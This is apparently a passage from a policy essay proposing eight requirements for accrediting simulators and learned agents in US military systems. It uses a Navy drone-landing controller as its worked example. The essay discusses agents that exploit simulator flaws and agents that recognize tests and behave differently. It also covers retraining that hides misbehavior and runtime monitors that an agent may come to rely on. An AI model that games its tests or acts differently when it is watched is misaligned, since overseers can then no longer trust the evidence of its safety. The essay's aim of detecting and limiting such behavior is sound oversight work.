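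Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, is binding. Its 2023 version requires realistic testing and designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force. Senior officials must review some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. If machine learning changes how a weapon operates, testers must recheck that it is safe and works as intended. The directive contains no procedure for validating a simulator against a learned policy. Its scope is in dispute. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

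Civil regulators have paid more attention to whether a simulator is credible. Under a 2022 EU regulation on automated driving, manufacturers can use virtual tests as evidence for approval if they show that their simulation tools are credible. UN guidelines break credibility into five properties: capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case but sets no pass mark. The committees drafting ED-324/ARP6983, an aviation standard for machine learning, planned a first version for models trained by supervised learning before deployment, which leaves out reinforcement learning. These rules would catch a badly built simulator but offer less help with an agent that exploits a well-built one or recognizes that it is in a simulation.

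A standard for learned agents could keep the Pentagon's existing validation procedure and add eight requirements, each aimed at a failure that testers have already encountered or can foresee. No authority has adopted all eight.

### Accredit the agent and the simulator as a pair

The Navy's simulator was accurate enough for a controller that landed the drone gently but badly wrong for one that dropped it onto the deck. An accreditation that names only the simulator and its purpose would cover both controllers. The accreditation should therefore name one policy, one version of the simulator and one operational envelope. Engineers can identify the policy with a fingerprint, a short code computed from the network's weights that changes if any weight changes.

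The fingerprint in the certificate has to come from the software that will be deployed. DoD warns in its manual that compressing a model or converting it to run on different hardware may affect its performance. It also notes that training twice on the same data can produce different models, so a description of the training isn't enough to identify the agent. For a language-model agent, the certificate should also name its instructions, its tools and any other agents it works with, since these can change what it does.

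Pentagon testers already work this way when they have to, as when they accredited the F-35's simulator for a single configuration of the aircraft. The method is simple, but every update voids the accreditation.

### Validate in the states the agent reaches

A drone that falls two meters with its motors off hits the deck at about 6.3 meters per second. If none of the Navy's live landings had exceeded 1 meter per second, the testers had no evidence about what errors the simulator would make at six times that speed.

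To find such gaps, testers can run the frozen policy through several thousand simulated landings, record the states it reaches, and calculate what share of the landings went outside the range of the live data. For the Navy's first controller, which landed hard once in a thousand landings, the share would be 0.1 percent. For a retrained controller that drops the drone half the time, it would be 50 percent. The standard could set a limit of, say, 1 percent and require testers who exceed it to either collect live data in the new states or test the affected parts in a laboratory.

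This works well for a few quantities but not for many. The live data might cover a drone's landing speed and its tilt separately but include no landing that combined the two. If testers track ten quantities and divide each into five bands, there are nearly ten million combinations (5^10), and no live program could cover more than a tiny fraction of them. Engineers have to decide which combinations matter, and they may leave out the one the agent exploits. DoD suggests measures of how closely a test dataset resembles the training data and the operational environment. Testers have no agreed equivalent for the states that an agent reaches by its own actions.

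### Register predictions about behavior

Before the live trials, testers should deposit a list of predictions with an office that has no stake in the result. The existing procedure already calls for predicting performance. For a learned agent, testers should also predict behavior, because two controllers with the same success rate can behave differently. The list should include how often the agent will abandon an approach, how fast it will touch down, and what it will do if it loses its position signal.

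Suppose the simulator predicts that the drone will abandon 2 percent of its approaches in strong wind, and it abandons six of the first 20. If the prediction were right, six or more abandoned approaches in 20 would occur about twice in a million such tests. The drone might still land safely every time, so a test of its success rate would not reveal the problem. But the abandoned approaches show testers that the simulator's prediction of how the drone behaves in strong wind is wrong and needs investigating.

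Observers should also log every behavior that no prediction covered. They can then roughly estimate how much remains unseen with the Good–Turing method, which ecologists apply to undiscovered species. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If 40 landings produce three kinds of surprise, each seen once, the chance that the next landing brings another new kind is about 3/40, or 7.5 percent. With so few surprises, the estimate is very uncertain, and it covers only what observers notice under the conditions of the trial. It is still better than the usual practice of treating each surprise as a separate incident.

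### Keep some scenarios and a simulator from the developers

Retraining an agent until it passes can hide misbehavior instead of removing it. Under DoD's manual, developers may retrain a model repeatedly until it reaches the required performance. As a safeguard, DoD requires an independent test set that contains no examples from the training data and includes unfamiliar conditions. A "trusted agent", meaning a person or office outside the development team, helps maintain the test set.

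Testers would need to withhold a second simulator from the learned agent, as well as the test scenarios. Otherwise the agent could exploit the same physics bug in every hidden scenario. A different team should build the second simulator, starting from live data instead of copying the first one's assumptions.

The certificate also has to state how many times the agent has taken the hidden test. If each fresh test has a 10 percent chance of missing a dangerous habit, an agent with that habit will pass at least one of five tests 41 percent of the time (1 − 0.9^5). A reader who sees only the pass would think the chance was 10 percent. Each failed attempt also uses up scenarios, so an authority that has 600 hidden scenarios and uses 100 per attempt can test six times before it has to write more.

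### Report how hard the search was and what it could find

A finding of no failures means little without a description of the search, as the new attacks on KataGo showed. The certificate should state the search method, the amount of compute used, the conditions the search could vary and the definition of failure. It should also list conditions the search could not produce, such as salt on the lens or people on the deck.

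Testers can measure how well a search detects faults by planting some in advance. Suppose an independent team plants 20 faults in copies of the controller and the search finds 17. The 95 percent confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 62 to 97 percent. Measuring this rate is useful for comparing two search methods, even if planted faults don't resemble the ones that training produces.

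Simulation has a clear advantage in covering combinations of conditions. The DoD's manual mentions combinatorial testing, which systematically tests the interactions between conditions. Ten conditions with four settings each have 4^10 combinations, or about 1.05 million. A fast simulator could run a landing in each, which would be impossible on a real ship.

### Measure test recognition

The certificate should report separately how well the agent can tell a test from real use and how much its behavior changes when it recognizes a test, because recognizing one doesn't by itself show that the agent is hiding anything.

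The existing methods for language models are imperfect, and nobody has established how large a change should block accreditation. For controllers, testers can swap cues in replayed approaches. If a different deck texture changes the controller's behavior in one pair of replays out of 100, testers need about 300 pairs for a 95 percent chance of seeing the change at least once. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook also recommends "cognitive instrumentation", which means recording the system's internal decision-making. Such records could show that a controller is using a cue even when its commands look normal.

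### Decide in advance when accreditation lapses

A program office under deadline pressure will be tempted to call each update minor. DoD requires program managers to set criteria for new tests after fielding but leaves the criteria to them. A standard for learned agents could specify that accreditation lapses when:

- the policy's fingerprint changes
- engineers change the simulator, the sensors or the mission
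- field data shows the agent in states outside the validated range
- someone finds a new way to break a similar agent

The last condition is unusual because the agent may not have changed. KataGo's December 2023 network did not change when researchers found the gift attack, but the earlier evidence of its strength became much less convincing.

Field data can trigger a review automatically if testers have registered predictions. Suppose the fleet makes 1,000 landings a month and the simulator predicts one hard landing a month. If that prediction is right, five or more would occur in about 0.4 percent of months, so a rule that suspends accreditation at five would cause a false alarm about once in 23 years.

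If accreditation lapses, testers could renew it without starting again. They could first rerun the hidden scenarios, repeat the search and compare the states that the old and new policies reach. If these match closely, a small number of live trials might be enough. Nobody has yet shown how few would be enough, because two networks can behave identically in every state that testers compare and still differ in another.

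### Limit the damage from what testing misses

Testing will leave some risk, and the certificate should state that risk as a number, along with the assumptions behind it. Where the risk is too high, runtime assurance can reduce the harm.

In a runtime assurance system, the learned controller proposes an action many times a second. Each time, a monitor calculates whether a simple backup controller could still bring the drone to safety after that action. If it could, the drone carries out the action; otherwise, the backup takes over. The US Air Force has used the same idea with human pilots since 2014 in the F-16's automatic ground-collision system, which pulls the aircraft up when it calculates that a crash is imminent.

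Suppose the drone's motors can produce thrust equal to twice its weight, so they can slow a fall as quickly as gravity speeds it up. If the learned controller cuts the motors two meters above the deck, the backup has to start braking by the time the drone has fallen one meter, which takes 0.45 seconds. If the motors take a tenth of a second to respond, the monitor has to act within 0.35 seconds, while the drone is still about 1.4 meters above the deck.

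The monitor needs only the drone's height and speed and a limit on touchdown speed, which engineers can take from the landing gear's specifications. It would have prevented the drop without any explanation of why the controller cut the motors, even though the simulator treated the gear as unbreakable. Because engineers only have to specify the harm and not the strategy that leads to it, runtime assurance is the best available answer to emergent misbehavior in physical systems.

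A monitor works only when engineers can express the harm as something a simple program can measure. Checking a descent rate is easy, but detecting that a web form led to homicide detectives would have been much harder. Some situations also have no safe backup, as when a drone with an almost empty battery has nowhere to land but a pitching deck. And an agent that trains with the monitor switched on may learn to rely on it. If the agent then needs the monitor to intervene ten times as often, the combined system fails ten times as often, even though the monitor is as good as before. Testers should therefore count every intervention as a failure of the agent.

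Interventions are also a useful warning sign after fielding, because they happen far more often than accidents. DoD asks testers to support automatic alerts, detection of changes in incoming data, and the ability to return to an earlier version of the software. A program that wants to be able to return to an earlier version has to keep that version's accreditation current.

### The requirements applied to the Navy's controller

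Suppose the Navy applies all eight requirements to the controller that it retrained for speed. The comparison of states shows touchdown speeds far above any in the live data. Engineers drop the landing gear from two meters in a laboratory, and it breaks. They correct the simulator, retrain the controller and freeze it. The table gives invented results for the frozen version and describes the state of the methods.

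| Requirement | What the certificate records | Do working methods exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Accredit the pair | Fingerprint of the flight software, simulator version, waves up to three meters | Yes |
| Validate where the agent goes | 0.4% of simulated landings outside the live range of speed and tilt | Yes for a few quantities, no for many combined |
| Register predictions | 11 of 12 correct, and one harmless surprise in 60 landings | Yes |
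| Hold back tests | Passed on the second attempt, in a second simulator | Yes, if someone pays for the simulator |
| Report the search | 10 million landings, 17 of 20 planted faults found, no people or salt in the model | Yes for known kinds of failure, no for new strategies |
| Measure test recognition | No change in 300 pairs with a swapped deck texture | Early methods for language models, almost none for controllers |
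| Set triggers for a lapse | Any new weights, or five hard landings in 1,000 | Yes for the triggers, no for how much retesting is enough |
| Cover the remaining risk | Monitor limits touchdown speed | Yes for physical limits, mostly no for other harm |

The 60 live landings included no failures, so by the 3/*n* rule the controller's failure rate is below 5 percent. That bound alone is far too high. But the Navy also ran the monitor through 3,000 dangerous descents on a test rig, and it caught all of them, so its miss rate is below 0.1 percent. Multiplying the two bounds gives 0.05 × 0.001, or at most one hard landing in 20,000. Each bound holds with 95 percent confidence, so the Navy can be at least 90 percent confident that both do. The calculation assumes that the monitor is as reliable in a real emergency as on the rig.

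The monitor can't detect a deckhand in the landing circle. The only bound on that danger from live data is still 5 percent, and even that doesn't apply because the landings took place on an empty deck. The Navy could reasonably accredit the simulator as support for landing on a cleared deck with the monitor running, and refuse to accredit it for landings with people nearby. The certificate would need to state this limit, since the word "accredited" alone would hide it.

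### Cost, secrecy and false confidence

If the Navy updated its controller every month and repeated the 60 live landings each time, it would need 720 landings a year, as well as new hidden scenarios and searches. Delay can be dangerous too, because a version with a known fault keeps flying while testers examine its replacement. Matching the amount of testing to the possible harm would help. DoD already uses risk assessments to decide how much operational testing a system gets, and the Navy could allow an urgent repair to fly early under tighter monitor limits. These measures reduce the cost, but the full list of requirements would still be too expensive for systems that can do little harm.

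Secrecy makes accreditation harder in two ways. Testers need the weights, training data and training methods, which companies regard as trade secrets. DoD tells testers to help write contracts that secure this access, and the F-35 program's licensing trouble shows the risk of going without it. The military also has reasons to hide the results. A list of conditions in which a drone fails could help an enemy defeat it, just as people learned to beat the Go program KataGo by studying the games of a program trained to attack it. The Pentagon could publish the number of attempts, the size of the search and the accreditation decision while classifying the failure conditions. Outsiders would then have to trust reviewers with security clearances, so those reviewers need to be independent and numerous enough to do the job.

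The most serious objection is that a certificate may make people less careful. Patriot crews trusted software that tests had shown to be unreliable, and a certificate for a learned agent could encourage the same trust with evidence that looks better. Developers would also learn what the authority measures, and a team that records only three quantities will easily show that its agent stays within the validated range. Expiry dates and a prominent list of exclusions would help, but commanders in a hurry will not always read them. If they treat accreditation as general approval, they might supervise the agent less closely than they would an uncertified one.

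### The case for fielding quickly

The Pentagon's current leaders think slow adoption is the greater danger. In a January strategy memorandum, the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate and creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. It also calls for deploying the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the department now treats such barriers as operational risks.

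There is a good argument for speed. Opponents adapt, so a drone that spends three years in testing may meet defenses that didn't exist when the tests began. Real use also provides evidence that simulators can't. Israeli users discovered the Patriot's clock error, and Waymo learned how safe its cars were by carrying passengers. The Department of War wants to put AI in operators' hands, collect their feedback within days and send out updates faster than an enemy can respond. The same memorandum funds better simulation, so the department isn't treating live experience as a substitute for simulated tests.

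Learning from use works when users can see the errors, survive them and report them to someone who will act. It works badly for rare failures, particularly if the software keeps changing. A hundred copies of an agent running continuously for 30 days accumulate 72,000 hours. Even if none fails, that supports an upper bound of only one failure per 24,000 hours, and the count restarts with each new model. Some errors also go unnoticed. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false murder tip, although it had complete records of what its model did.

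Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, agree that many of the old barriers were overdue for removal but think the 30-day target defeats its own purpose, because operators will learn not to trust a model whose failures nobody has mapped and will stop using it. They also note that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 repeated the target. The memorandum made assurance one of its four aims but did not name an office to provide it or direct money to it.

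The target applies to commercial frontier models, which are mostly generative, and DoD excluded generative AI from its manual on operational testing. So the systems with the shortest deadline have the least specific test rules. This may be acceptable for a model that drafts documents, since a person can read the draft, but it is not acceptable for an agent that can fire a weapon or change a database.

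The board can't waive initial operational testing of major weapon programs, because Congress requires it by law. The eight requirements would be department policy unless Congress enacted them, so the board could presumably waive them one by one. A standard that depends on policy alone should at least require the board to record each waiver on the certificate, so that a commander knows which checks were skipped.

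### Who could do the work

DOT&E is the natural office to take responsibility for such a standard, but it has recently lost much of its staff. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to eliminate functions that the law doesn't require. He estimated that the changes would save $300 million a year. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, reviewed the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The authorized civilian positions it lists for each part of the office add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives a higher starting figure of 126 positions, 106 of them filled.

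The number of programs that the office oversees fell too, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some programs had ended or merged, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programs to cover, including some in fields they didn't know well. They thought this made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults. For learned agents, losing expertise matters more than losing staff, because an evaluator who can't judge a search for failures has to rely on the developer's assessment of it.

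Many learned agents may never reach this office. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the office's oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 active programs on the "middle tier" pathway, which the Pentagon uses to field new technology quickly. The office had received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to expand its oversight of these programs. Its staff told GAO that the services could use the pathway to avoid some operational tests.

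The Pentagon's AI office is also short of staff. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) counts 378 reported uses of AI across the department and finds that the office in charge of its guidelines on responsible AI has trouble with staffing and coordination. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office had filled three of its ten authorized positions by February.

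GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), four said none of their project's requirements matched the department's principles for responsible AI. Four had not identified the operational risks, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment. GAO cautions that these ten projects don't represent all 378. But without monitoring, a project team could not use field data to decide when accreditation should lapse, and it would have little chance of learning from the system's use.

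These offices could start with the requirements that take little labor. A clerk can record fingerprints, failed attempts, waivers and predictions, and those records would make it much harder to pass off a retrained agent as the one testers approved. Hidden simulators, failure searches and tests of recognition need specialists. The services' own test agencies and outside research centers could supply some of those specialists, but DOT&E would still need enough experts to check the results. Until DOT&E has them, the Pentagon should accredit simulators only for agents whose worst failures a simple monitor can stop.
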